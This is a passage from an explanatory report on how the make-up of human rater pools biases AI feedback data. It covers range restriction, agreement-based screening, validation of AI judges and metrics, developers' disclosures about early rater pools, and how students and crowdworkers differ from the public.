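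Both conditions concern people outside the pool, so the pool's own data can't fully test them. Suppose that all raters are between 20 and 45, that age makes no difference to preferences in that range, and that the preference for simpler answers grows with age after 60. The correlation between age and preference in the pool is zero. The formula multiplies $U$ by that correlation, so it returns zero however large $U$ is. The younger raters' answers couldn't have revealed what older people want, and the formula only extends the younger raters' trend to ages where nobody was asked.

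Even a perfect correction for range restriction would be of limited use to a developer, because it only estimates how strongly a trait and a preference are correlated. A reward model learns from people's choices between particular answers, and the correction can't supply the choices that people missing from the rater pool would have made.

### Selecting on the trait, on something else, or on the judgement

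So far, recruitment has depended only on the trait under study, which psychologists call direct range restriction. More often, people enter a pool because of something else related to the trait, which makes the restriction indirect. Hunter and colleagues give volunteering as an example, since willingness to volunteer can restrict the range of many traits at once. People may also take part because of the judgement they want to give, like the voters in the Dutch book prize.

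These routes can produce similar correlations but very different errors. The table uses the earlier example of caution and liking for safety warnings, which have a correlation of 0.50 in the population. Each restricted pool includes only the top half of the population on some measure. The last column shows how much someone one standard deviation less cautious than average would like warnings, as predicted by the pool's best-fitting line. The correct prediction is −0.50, or half a standard deviation below average.

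| Who takes part | Correlation | Slope | Prediction for a less cautious person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| The more cautious half | 0.33 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| The top half on a third trait that correlates 0.50 with both | 0.41 | 0.41 | −0.17 |
| The half who like warnings more | 0.33 | 0.22 | +0.50 |
| The top half on caution and liking for warnings added together | 0.04 | 0.04 | +0.62 |

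These values assume normal distributions. The correlations are within 0.01 of those Sackett and colleagues report for the same kinds of selection.

When people take part because of their caution alone, the correlation weakens but the slope doesn't change. The pool's less cautious members are typical of people with their level of caution, so the developer can still learn how caution relates to liking warnings and, if the relationship is linear, extend it to less cautious people. When people take part because they like warnings, the correlation is just as low, and the slope falls by more than half. The few incautious people in this pool are there because they are unusually fond of warnings. A developer who took them as typical would predict that incautious people like warnings more than average, when they actually like them less.

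The last row is the most extreme. If people qualify on the sum of two things, anyone low on one must be high on the other, which nearly cancels the real relationship. Selecting people this way can also create a false relationship. In a simulation by Sackett and colleagues, two unrelated variables correlated −0.47 among the half of people with the highest combined score. They also found the effect among 1,787 medical and dental students in Belgium, admitted on a composite that included a science test and a test of cognitive ability. The two tests correlated only 0.13 among these students, and 0.46 after a correction based on the composite.

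Sackett and colleagues observe that in hiring, the outcome can't be part of the selection score. But a rater's judgement can affect whether they appear in the data, as can their traits. A chatbot user, for example, may click a feedback button partly because of their temperament and partly because of what they think of the answer.

The wrong correction can therefore badly mislead a researcher. Applying the formula for direct restriction to the Belgian data would have raised 0.13 only to 0.16. The right formula for indirect restriction needs data on whatever determined who took part, and Hunter and colleagues say such data are rarely available. Their alternative doesn't need those data, but it assumes that selection affects the outcome only through the trait being studied. Among raters, that would mean that willingness to do online piecework is related to a liking for warnings only through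 caution, which nobody has a good reason to believe in general.

Psychologists still disagree about how much indirect restriction matters. Hunter and colleagues estimated that earlier research had understated the correlation between mental ability and job performance by about 25% because it used the wrong correction. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, argue that flaws in how researchers applied corrections had distorted many published estimates. According to *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, they hold that the ratio $u$ tends to be 0.90 or higher when selection is indirect. At 0.90, a correlation of 0.50 would fall only to 0.46, so correcting it would hardly be worthwhile.

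How much range restriction hides in a rater pool will depend on the trait. A pool of university students might have an age spread of three years, against 18 or so among all adults. The ratio of the two spreads, $u$, would then be one sixth, and a correlation of 0.50 between age and a preference among all adults would show up as 0.10 in the pool. But the same students might vary nearly as much as the public in how cautious they are.

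This unevenness also makes it risky to rank traits by how strongly they correlate with preferences in the pool. Dunbar and Linn consider two predictors that correlate 0.50 and 0.45 with an outcome, and 0.50 with each other. Selecting only the top 30% on the stronger predictor lowers its correlation with the outcome to 0.29 and the weaker predictor's to 0.33. In the same way, recruiting mostly graduates could weaken education's correlation with preferences so much that a developer wrongly concludes education matters less than age.

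A rater pool can also exaggerate differences between people. Carretta and Ree (2021), in *Correction for Range Restriction*, call this range enhancement, and one cause is comparing extreme groups while leaving out the middle. If a developer recruited committed partisans from both sides, so that political outlook had one and a half times its normal spread, a correlation of 0.50 with outlook would rise to 0.65, and the public would look more divided than it is.

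### Why a uniform pool agrees with itself

Range restriction lowers correlations between traits and preferences, but it can raise agreement between raters. People who share a background may share reactions that the rest of the population lacks, and their agreement can look like evidence that the ratings are good.

A simple model shows how this works. Suppose each rating is the sum of three independent parts:

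- how good the answer seems to people in general
- how much the rater's group likes this particular answer more or less than people in general do
- noise that belongs to one rater on one occasion

Suppose each part has a variance of 1, so ratings have a total variance of 3, and the population consists of many equal-sized groups. The correlation between two raters is the variance they share divided by the total. Raters from different groups share only the first part, so their ratings correlate at 1/3, or 0.33. Raters from the same group share the first two parts, so their ratings correlate at 2/3, or 0.67, and by the usual standards the single-group pool has much better data.

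Asking more people from that group averages out the noise and leaves the first two parts, with a combined variance of 2. In the average of the whole population, the groups' particular likes and dislikes cancel out, which leaves only the first part, with a variance of 1. The covariance between the two averages is also 1, so their correlation is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2 \times 1}} \approx 0.71$$

This is the ceiling even if every member of the group rates every answer. Just two raters from different groups reach it, because the variance of their average is also 1 + 2/2 = 2.

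The next table compares the two kinds of pool. Reliability here means the expected correlation between a pool's average ratings and those of a second pool of the same size, recruited the same way.

| Raters per answer | One group: reliability | One group: correlation with the population | Different groups: reliability | Different groups: correlation with the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
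| 3 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

With three raters per answer, a common number in rating work, the single-group pool has a reliability of 0.86 and the mixed pool only 0.60. A developer choosing between them by reliability would pick the single group, although the mixed pool is closer to the population. Dropping raters because they disagree with the others can also make a pool more reliable but less like the population.

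The model leaves out differences in how harshly groups score. If a group scores every answer lower by the same amount, its average falls, but its ranking of the answers and the correlations stay the same. The problem here comes from groups that rank the answers differently.

The harm done by a uniform pool depends on the middle variance, the one between groups, and 1 is an arbitrary choice. If it were 0.1, raters from the same group would correlate 0.52 and raters from different groups 0.48, and one group's average would correlate 0.95 with the population's. A uniform pool would then be adequate for most purposes. A researcher can't tell from one group's data which case applies, because what people in general like and what only this group likes always appear together there, and statistical analysis can't separate them. Separating them requires at least some ratings of the same answers by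 people from other groups.

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) gives a real example from SummEval, a dataset for evaluating automatic summaries, in which three experts and five crowdworkers rated the same 1,600 summaries. Each panel's average ratings were reliable, but one AI judge's scores correlated between 0.43 and 0.61 with the experts' ratings and between 0.03 and 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers weren't answering at random, or their averages would not have been reliable. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' no better than the AI judge's scores did. Making the judge 64 times larger didn't close the gap.

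The usual correction for noisy raters would not have revealed a problem, because it is based on reliability and both panels were reliable. The finding doesn't show which panel was right. The experts are probably the better standard for catching factual errors in summaries. Five crowdworkers might better predict what ordinary readers like, though they are a small, self-selected group.

### When the answers are too alike

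Range restriction can also affect the items being rated. If all the answers in a test set are about equally good, raters have few clear differences to agree on, so their agreement falls even if they rate just as carefully.

In the three-part model, suppose a developer replaces varied answers with more similar ones, cutting the variance in general quality from 1 to 0.25. If the other two variances stay the same, the correlation between raters from different groups falls from 0.33 to 0.11, while raters from the same group still correlate 0.56. The correlation between one group's average and the population's falls from 0.71 to 0.45, so a pool drawn from one group becomes a worse guide to the population's preferences as the answers become more similar in quality.

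Who is in the rater pool may matter more as models improve. Almost any pool will choose a fluent answer over gibberish, but when both answers are competent, more of the difference between them may be a matter of taste, on which groups can disagree. That disagreement can shrink, however, if the answers also become more alike. Groups have nothing to disagree about when two answers are nearly identical, so uniform candidate answers can hide differences between people that more varied answers would reveal.

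A related problem affects yes-or-no labels. Common agreement coefficients, including Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, subtract the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Suppose two raters agree on 90% of answers. If each calls half the answers harmful, they would agree on 50% by chance, and a coefficient that corrects for chance agreement is 0.80. If each calls only 10% harmful, they would agree on 82% by chance, and the coefficient drops to 0.44. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports this pattern in four sets of texts in which fewer than 14% of labels were positive. Coders agreed on more than 85% of the labels, yet alpha was below 0.45. With only 100 texts in a set, changing one label could change alpha substantially.

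The lower figure reflects real disagreement about which answers are harmful. In the example with 10% harmful, both raters label the same 5% of answers harmful, and each labels a different further 5%. They therefore agree on only a third of the answers that at least one of them calls harmful, so the data are a poor guide to which answers are harmful, even though most labels match. But a developer can't use coefficients from two datasets to tell which had more careful raters unless harmful answers were about equally common in both.

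The same happens when supervisors rate employees. Hunter and colleagues take an average reliability of 0.47 for ratings of people already in a job, and calculate that in a realistic case it would be 0.50 if the employer had hired from the whole range of applicants. Both the restriction and its effect are mild in this example.

### Checking automatic metrics and judges

Developers often validate an automatic quality measure by correlating its scores with human ratings. A narrow range of items can lower this correlation, just as a narrow range of a trait among people can lower correlations with that trait. Suppose a measure correlates 0.80 with human ratings on a varied set of answers. On a set where the measure's scores have half the spread, the formula gives a correlation of 0.55, even though the measure and the raters are the same.

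Ragano, Becerra Martinez and Hines (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, illustrate this with 1,000 simulated data points that have an overall correlation of 0.80. When they divided the points into three equal groups by score, the correlation within each group differed substantially from 0.80. For normally distributed data, the formula predicts about 0.58 in the top and bottom thirds and 0.31 in the middle third. Researchers who collect real recordings or images often don't know the range of quality in their collection until the ratings come in, so the correlation may depend as much on which items they collected as on how good the measure is.

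Range restriction can almost eliminate a correlation. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, studied ROUGE, a long-established metric that counts how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Researchers usually tested ROUGE by comparing summarization systems of very different quality. When Deutsch and colleagues compared only pairs of systems whose ROUGE scores differed by the small amounts commonly reported as progress, their best estimate of the metric's correlation with human judgement was close to zero. ROUGE could distinguish good systems from bad ones, but it was almost no help in judging the small improvements for which researchers were using it.

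*Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer* (2022) tested metrics for systems that rewrite informal sentences in a formal style. The study ranked the systems by human ratings and recalculated the correlations between the metrics and the ratings on fewer and fewer of the best systems, down to the top three, then did the same for the worst. The correlations fell in both cases. Because the study selected systems by the human ratings, the formula for direct restriction would not recover the original relationship between a metric and the ratings.

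*The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) notes that one or two very good or very bad systems can have the opposite effect, greatly inflating the correlation. Adding a broken system to a test is therefore an easy way to make a metric look better. An alternative measure is how often the metric scores the better of two systems higher. This is easier to interpret, but it still depends on how close in quality the two systems in each pair are.

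The same problem arises when evaluating AI judges. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) first required a correlation of at least 0.80 with human ratings. Of 54 judges, 36 passed, and 27 of those also passed a second test based on Cohen's kappa. A fixed threshold is reasonable for comparing judges on one set of answers, but it doesn't carry over to another set, because a judge that barely passes on varied answers could fail badly on answers that are similar to each other.

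*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) compares one judge's scores for the quality of analogies with the average scores of fifteen raters in the United States. The rank correlation was 0.81 for answers from Qwen-2.5-14B but 0.50 for answers from Llama-3.1-8B. The paper attributes the lower figure to smaller differences between Llama's answers. By the formula, range restriction alone would explain the gap if the spread of the Llama answers were a little over two-fifths that of the Qwen answers. That is possible, but each correlation is based on only 30 items, and the judge may have been worse at scoring Llama's analogies.

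Sometimes the range is narrow because the judge gives similar scores to different responses. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), researchers had AI judges score each response ten times. The scores bunched near the top of the scale, with many ties, and at least one in five differed from the judge's most frequent score for that response. The responses may have differed a good deal in ways the scores didn't show. The remedy in this case is a better scoring method. If the range is narrow because the answers in the test set are similar, the test needs more varied answers or more ratings of each.

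Ragano and colleagues propose counting only pairs of items that human raters clearly distinguish. The resulting index was more stable than ordinary correlations when the range was narrow or the raters varied. This rule makes sense for sound or image quality, where an uncertain ranking is often noise. For preferences, it could remove the most important cases. If half the population strongly prefers one answer and half strongly prefers the other, the average ratings are equal, and the index would leave the pair out. A judge could then get a perfect score without being tested on answers that divide people.

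Reducing each item to one correct label has a similar effect, because it removes the differences between raters before the comparison. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compared this practice with methods that keep those differences. They also allowed for raters who find both "yes" and "no" reasonable but have to choose one. They used five commercial language models to judge whether comments were toxic. The judge that looked best under the standard method performed 34% worse than the one they would have selected by accounting for the raters' differences.

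A more useful validation would report how much the answers varied and how well the judge did on closely matched pairs. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) recommends collecting new human judgements on the output of the best current systems, because high correlations on older collections mostly reflect large gaps in quality. Narayanan's results suggest that the validation should also identify the panel that gave the human ratings. In that study, changing the panel lowered the AI judge's correlation from around 0.5 to almost zero on the same summaries.

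## What developers and reporters have disclosed about rater pools

To judge how far a rater pool differs from its target population, we need to know who was in it. For a few early systems, the developers' own papers partly answer this. These papers are the most direct evidence because the developers knew whom they had hired. But they usually describe the raters and not the ratings, so they can give a poor picture of the data when a few raters produce most of the ratings.

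### Three early pools

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the InstructGPT researchers hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. They kept the group small to stay in close contact with raters, and answered questions in a shared chat room. Raters ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields six to 36 preference pairs. The 33,000 or so training prompts therefore produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, less any ties. To save money, the researchers collected only one rater's judgment for most comparisons, so the data can't show whether a second rater would have disagreed on those.

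The pool's best-known demographic figures, 22% Filipino and 22% Bangladeshi, come from a voluntary survey that 19 raters answered. The published percentages are consistent with 18 raters having answered the nationality question: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries. If the pool had exactly 40 members, 22 of them gave no nationality, and Filipinos could have made up anywhere from 10% to 65% of the pool. Of the 19 who replied, 17 had a university degree, about three quarters were under 35 and nobody was 65 or over.

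The prompts also came from a narrow group, mostly customers using OpenAI's test interface, and about 96% of the data was in English. For most of the project, customers had to join a waiting list to get access, and OpenAI employees had supplied the first names on it. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this skewed the customer group towards the company's own networks.

Anthropic's researchers began with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, as described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). They invited workers in the United States who held MTurk's "Masters" qualification. They had also tried a wider group of MTurk workers, including people in other countries, but thought the quality considerably lower. They excluded workers outside the United States from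 the sampling frame based on spot-checks, not a systematic study.

They found that roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. By Kish's formula for effective sample size, with each person's share of the data as their weight, the pool was equivalent to at most 31 people who each did the same amount, even if the 20 divided their 80% equally and however many others supplied the rest. The published datasets contain about 162,000 comparisons, so if the 80% figure held throughout the project, the 20 made an average of about 6,500 each.

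Bai and colleagues reviewed these busy workers and kept a list of "select" raters, to which they added people from Upwork. About half of the 30 or so select raters came from each site, but the MTurk half usually supplied 80% to 85% of the group's weekly comparisons. A typical MTurk rater therefore supplied four to six times as many comparisons as a typical Upwork rater. One reason was that MTurk raters were paid by the task and Upwork raters by the hour, so the pay arrangements helped determine whose preferences counted most, though nobody seems to have intended this.

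Anthropic's demographic survey covered 28 select raters and 115 other workers. Of the other workers, 39% were 45 or older, compared with 11% of the select raters, none of whom was over 54. The other workers mainly did red teaming, which means trying to provoke harmful answers, so combining the two groups would give a misleading picture of the people who decided what counted as helpful.

OpenAssistant, an open-source project, relied on volunteers. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 contributors wrote messages in 35 languages and supplied 461,292 quality ratings. English and Spanish dominated. The project grew out of the English-speaking open-source community, and well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning publicized it, so the mix of languages reflected who had heard about it.

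Kilcher and colleagues posted a demographic survey on the project's Discord chat server and received 270 replies, or 2% of the volunteers. Of the respondents, 89.1% were men, and the median age was 26. The researchers warn that active contributors were more likely to see the survey and answer it. The figures are therefore a doubtful guide to all 13,500 volunteers, but perhaps a better guide to the ratings, because active contributors also supplied more of them. A chart in the paper shows that a few "power users" contributed a large share, though the text doesn't give a number. The site awarded points and ranked contributors on leaderboards, which probably encouraged these users.

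| | InstructGPT | Anthropic, 2022 | OpenAssistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | Upwork and Scale AI | MTurk in the United States, and Upwork | Volunteers online |
| Raters | About 40 | About 30 select raters, plus a larger group | Over 13,500 volunteers, not all of whom rated |
| Replies to the demographic survey | 19 | 28 select, 115 others | 270 |
| Data from the busiest few | Not stated | About 80% from roughly 20 people | A "significant proportion" |
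| Main check on raters | Agreement with the researchers | Quality of their writing | Votes by other users, and moderators |

Other research teams also described their pools, and several had limited the sampling frame to one country. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), the paper on DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, used only residents of the United Kingdom whose first language was English. Its demographic tables cover 533 people, according to the comparison of early pools in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). *STAR* (2024), a study of red teaming, used only residents of the United States, "for logistical reasons". OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) surveyed 21 of its raters, who were disproportionately white and American. That paper also argued that rater pools should include members of the groups a model will affect, at least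 for tasks on which people might disagree about what the model should do.

### Hiring people who agree

InstructGPT's researchers chose their raters with a four-part test:

1. The researchers marked which items in a set of prompts and answers were sensitive, meaning likely to arouse strong negative feelings. Candidates marked the same items, and the researchers measured how often the two sets of marks matched.
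2. Candidates ranked several answers to the same customer prompt by overall quality. The researchers compared these rankings with their own.
3. Candidates wrote answers to a few delicate prompts, and the researchers scored each answer from 1 to 7.
4. Candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech. The researchers wanted a team that covered many groups between them, but for legal reasons could not hire by demographic traits.

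The researchers then chose people who had done well on all four parts, with soft cut-offs of 75% agreement on the first two and a score of 6 out of 7 on the third. They worked from anonymized results, which guarded against favoring particular people, but the selection could still favor certain opinions.

The second part selected candidates on the same kind of judgements that those hired would later make to produce training data. In the earlier examples, people's preferences affected whether they chose to take part, whereas here the employer used those preferences to decide whom to hire. Weighting by age or nationality can't correct for this, since the people hired from every age group and country are those who ranked answers much as the researchers did.

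A made-up test shows how strong the effect can be. Candidates judge a set of pairs and must match the researchers on 75% of them to pass. Some candidates guess. Others are careful but have different values from the researchers, and match them 60% of the time. A third group is also careful but has similar values, and matches them 80% of the time.

| Candidate | Chance of passing with 20 pairs | Chance of passing with 100 pairs |
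|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 2% | Almost zero |
| Careful, with different values | 13% | 0.1% |
| Careful, with similar values | 80% | 91% |

If the two careful groups apply in equal numbers, 86% of the careful people who pass the short test share the researchers' values, compared with more than 99% for the long test. Test designers normally prefer a longer test because it measures people more accurately, but here accuracy makes the pool more uniform. The test keeps out people who guess, but it also turns away most of the careful people who disagree with the researchers, and scores alone don't distinguish the two groups.

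Developers other than OpenAI also followed this practice. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, lists two standard criteria for screening raters, agreement with each other and agreement with experts. It reports that developers keep only raters who agree closely with experts.

### How well the defence holds up

One defence of agreement screening is that it removes careless work. Coyne accepts the other, that it suits raters whose role is to extend the designers' judgement.

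InstructGPT offers a rough test of the first defence, because Ouyang and colleagues also hired a group from the same vendors without screening them. The screened raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time and the unscreened raters 77.3%, a gap larger than the margins of error of about 1.5 points for each figure. If screening had mainly removed careless people, the screened raters should have agreed more often than the unscreened ones. Range restriction should also have raised their agreement, because people chosen for their similarity to the researchers should resemble each other.

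This result doesn't support the idea that the vendors' unscreened workers were too careless to use, but it also doesn't prove that screening failed. The unscreened raters produced no training data, and if the answers they compared differed more in quality, they would have found it easier to agree.

Bai and colleagues spot-checked raters' writing instead of screening for agreement. They guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also be good judges. When they later compared their own choices with their raters' on about 320 examples, the two matched only about 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They still trained models that their raters strongly preferred to the earlier ones.

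Some of that disagreement was probably noise. The largest reward model, trained on the raters' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did. Random errors tend to cancel out when a model learns from many thousands of choices, but a preference most raters shared would have remained in the model. This evidence suggests that a developer can reduce the effect of some careless ratings by collecting more data, without rejecting any raters.

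Bai and colleagues also found a problem with using agreement to measure quality. When raters reviewed one another's conversations, those who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because choosing between two answers was harder. A developer who dropped the low scorers would lose some of the people doing the most demanding work. Checking the writing also biases the pool, toward fluent and probably better-educated people. If education affects which answers people like, the result is indirect range restriction.

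The second defence is stronger, but it only partly fits what InstructGPT's researchers were trying to do. They wanted raters who were "sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups", which in Coyne's terms is closer to evidence about a community than to extension. Yet the first part of their test scored candidates against the researchers' own view of what was sensitive. If a phrase insulted Bangladeshis and no researcher knew it, a Bangladeshi candidate who flagged it would lose a mark. The fourth part was meant to broaden the team's knowledge, but it relied on candidates' own opinion of their abilities.

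Ouyang and colleagues checked whether their results held for other people. The unscreened raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened ones did. The researchers also divided the screened raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the left-out raters with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for raters whose choices were in the training data.

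Both results are reassuring about people in the same sampling frame, because they show that the reward models had learned more than the quirks of a few individuals. But all five groups had passed the same test, and the unscreened raters came from the same vendors, so any preference common to the whole frame would have gone unnoticed. The comparison with GPT-3 was also easy to win, because GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions at all and almost any pool would prefer a model that did. Ouyang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and say it leaves open how the models perform for broader groups and on prompts where people disagree.

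Thousands of volunteers took part in OpenAssistant, but its guidelines asked them to rank answers by how well they followed rules the organizers had written, not by personal beliefs. Several volunteers ranked each set of answers, and software merged their rankings with a voting method called ranked pairs, which accepts the most lopsided head-to-head results first and skips any that would contradict those already accepted. The merged ranking shows the order of the answers but not the size of the majority behind it.

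### The workforce now

Developers have published far less about today's raters, and much of what is publicly known comes from reporters. Reporters describe thousands of contractors, compared with about 40 for InstructGPT. Specialist firms now recruit graduates and professionals to judge work in their own fields, partly through job platforms for students. In 2026, some raters lost their rating work because they had used AI to do it.

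Readers cannot tell from a headcount in the thousands how old the raters are, what nationality or education they have, or how many ratings each person supplies. A large pool is not necessarily representative either, because recruiting more people through the same channel does not reduce the sampling bias. In Anthropic's 2022 data, a very small number of the workers supplied most of the feedback.

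Hiring professionals makes sense for factual questions in their own fields. It becomes a problem when the same people also rate tone, humor or political balance, where a degree in pharmacy, for example, gives their preferences no special standing. Hiring professionals may also be a smaller change than it appears, because nearly all of the InstructGPT raters who answered the survey already had degrees. The newer pools may differ more in what their members studied than in whether they went to university.

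Recruiting through student job platforms also narrows the sampling frame, because people with no recent connection to a university are unlikely to see the offer. Students vary so little in age that range restriction could hide most of any link between age and preferences.

Ratings made with AI are a more awkward problem, because they don't reflect the rater's own preferences. If a 60-year-old nurse pastes two answers into a chatbot and submits its choice, the dataset records that choice as the nurse's preference. If the developer also gives the nurse's ratings extra weight because the nurse belongs to an under-represented group, the chatbot's choice will count several times.

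Agreement checks may not catch raters who cheat by consulting a chatbot, and a screening test based on agreement might favor them. Raters who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree with each other, and they could also agree often with the researchers. Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the company's researchers at least as often as the human raters did, and today's chatbots are far more capable than that model.

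Kilcher and colleagues faced an early version of the problem in 2023, when some OpenAssistant volunteers submitted ChatGPT text as their own. They banned the volunteers they caught and searched messages for phrases such as "as a large language model". Ratings are often just clicks, which contain no phrases to search for. The number of people employers caught and dismissed is weak evidence of how many were doing it.

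### What audits of the documents found

In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) read OpenAI's public technical reports, system cards and product documents from 2017 onward, focusing on how the company selected raters and what it told them to do. They conclude that current disclosure is not enough for outsiders to judge whether a deployed system reflects a plurality of views.

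They compare human feedback with two older practices: surveys, because developers collect and combine people's judgements, and content moderation, because those judgements help determine what a model may write. As surveys, current methods fall short on defining the population and on construct validity, which is whether a question measures what the researcher thinks it does. As moderation, they build rules about acceptable answers so deeply into the model that outsiders have trouble examining them. D'Alonzo and colleagues add that developers tell raters in advance what good behavior is, then filter out disagreement or collapse it into one signal.

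Even if raters are meant only to extend the designers' judgement, and so don't have to meet survey standards for representing a population, outsiders still need developers to disclose whose judgement that is and what instructions the raters had. For example, InstructGPT's researchers told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same 40 people could have chosen different answers in the two stages, and data on their ages and nationalities wouldn't explain the change.

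*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) applies ten questions to the public documents for six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. One question covers how the developer hired, selected and prepared its raters. Chalkidis found that the documents mostly explain the rating task itself, such as whether raters compare two answers or edit them. They contain little about how developers chose and trained raters or how the raters' backgrounds might have affected the data. As the models improved, the documents devoted more space to benchmark results and new capabilities and less to how developers had collected feedback.

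OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper has a page on hiring and a full demographic table, but for GPT-4 and later models *Decoding Alignment* records "no further information". The audit also describes InstructGPT's raters as based mainly in Southeast Asia (53%) and the United States (17%), but in the original table these are the shares who gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian and who had American nationality. The paper has no table of where raters lived. Its ethnicity table also has no South Asian category, so some of the "Southeast Asians" may have been Bangladeshis who picked the nearest option.

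The audit probably makes the industry look more open than it is. Chalkidis left out the French developer Mistral because its documents barely discussed alignment, and did not consider DeepSeek or Kimi. The audit is a working paper that covers documents up to August 2025. Chalkidis wrote it alone and had to search the appendices of very long reports, and may have missed something.

### Pools that nobody has described

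An audit of documents cannot detect a rater pool that the documents leave out. The best-described pools are those in research papers, but a company may have used other raters for the product that followed. Chalkidis had to use the 2022 Anthropic research as the documentation for the first Claude model because nothing else was available. Readers cannot tell from the paper whether those few dozen MTurk and Upwork workers supplied most of the ratings behind Claude or only some of them.

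A report that doesn't mention raters is also ambiguous, because developers increasingly train on feedback from AI. The developer may have needed few raters, or it may have hired thousands and chosen not to discuss them. Chalkidis worries that such omissions hide the labor involved. Readers also can't tell whether a model's preferences came from people, from another model, or from people whose ratings had trained that other model.

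A rater pool can change during a project, even if the developer has described it. Bai and colleagues note that the mix of workers shifted during their project and that rater quality probably improved. A demographic survey taken in one month would not describe the people who supplied ratings in another. An outsider calculating a reward model's bias would need each rating linked to an anonymous rater, that rater's relevant traits, and the instructions in force at the time. None of the demographic tables for these early pools includes those links.

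## Surveys comparing students and crowdworkers with the public

Developers have published too little about their raters for outsiders to calculate how far a pool differs from the public. But psychologists and survey researchers have recruited through many of the same channels for decades, and some have asked the same questions of students or crowdworkers and of a broader sample. Their results show how much people from these channels differ from everyone else, and on what kinds of question. Hardly any of the questions were about chatbot answers, however, so the results can't show how biased a particular reward model is.

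### Students differ from the public unpredictably

In 1986 the social psychologist David Sears warned that psychology rested on a "narrow data base" of college students. According to Basil's *Student Samples in Research*, Sears worried that students might have a weaker sense of self than older adults, a greater need for peer approval, stronger cognitive skills than average, and more willingness to comply with authority. Any of these traits could matter in a rater pool. For example, people who comply readily may follow a developer's guidelines closely and reveal little of their own taste. Sears's argument was conceptual, however, and Druckman and Kam (2009) point out in *Students as Experimental Participants* that he offered no evidence that student samples had actually misled anyone.

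Peterson (2001), in *On the Use of College Students in Social Science Research*, used 30 meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) to compare 65 psychological and behavioral relationships in students and in other adults, with more than 350,000 participants. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Random is That?*, nearly one in five of the relationships ran in opposite directions in the two groups, and in another 29% the larger effect was at least twice the smaller. Peterson found no systematic pattern in the differences, so a researcher could not have predicted which student findings would fail to hold for other adults.

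Peterson's "other adults" were often another narrow group, such as housewives. Hanel and Vione (2016), in *Do Student Samples Provide an Accurate Estimate of the General Public?*, made a better comparison by using the World Values Survey, in which people in many countries answer the same questions. Their data covered 84,737 people in 59 countries, including 6,352 students, and they treated everyone else as the general public. They compared the two groups on five personality traits and seven attitudes, including trust in strangers, confidence in political institutions, and how justifiable people find things like abortion or taking a bribe.

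Averaged over all the countries, students differed from the public by at most a quarter of a standard deviation on each of the twelve variables. Within single countries the gaps were often larger, mostly up to half a standard deviation and occasionally as much as 0.8. The direction also varied by country, with students less conscientious than the public in Brazil, China and Germany but more conscientious in Colombia and Pakistan. Of 537 comparisons, each covering one variable in one country, 175 gave at least moderate evidence of a difference, 322 gave at least moderate evidence of no difference, and 40 were inconclusive.

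Even half a standard deviation can skew a reward model. Suppose people choose the blunt answer if they score above the public's median on some trait, so the public splits evenly. If the trait is normally distributed and students average half a standard deviation higher, 69% of them will choose the blunt answer. A reward model trained on their choices would score that answer about 0.8 points higher, even though the public has no overall preference.

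The gap between students and the public varies by country, so a developer can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. Hanel and Vione expected larger gaps in countries that value personal autonomy, but this held for only one of twelve variables, attitudes to dishonest or illegal behavior. Comparisons between countries are distorted most, because the errors from the two student samples can add up. In their example, Chinese students were 1.38 standard deviations more open to new experiences than Pakistani students, while the difference between the general publics was 0.15. A developer that recruited only students in both countries could similarly misjudge how users' preferences differ between them.

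Students differ from the public more consistently in games played for money. In the Dictator Game, one player decides how much of a sum to share with a stranger, who has no say. *The Weirdest People in the World?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) reports that adults in Missouri offered 47% on average and first-year students 32%. Students also scored at the low end on measures of trust, fairness and cooperation. Age seems to be part of the reason, since offers in such games keep rising until people are about 24.

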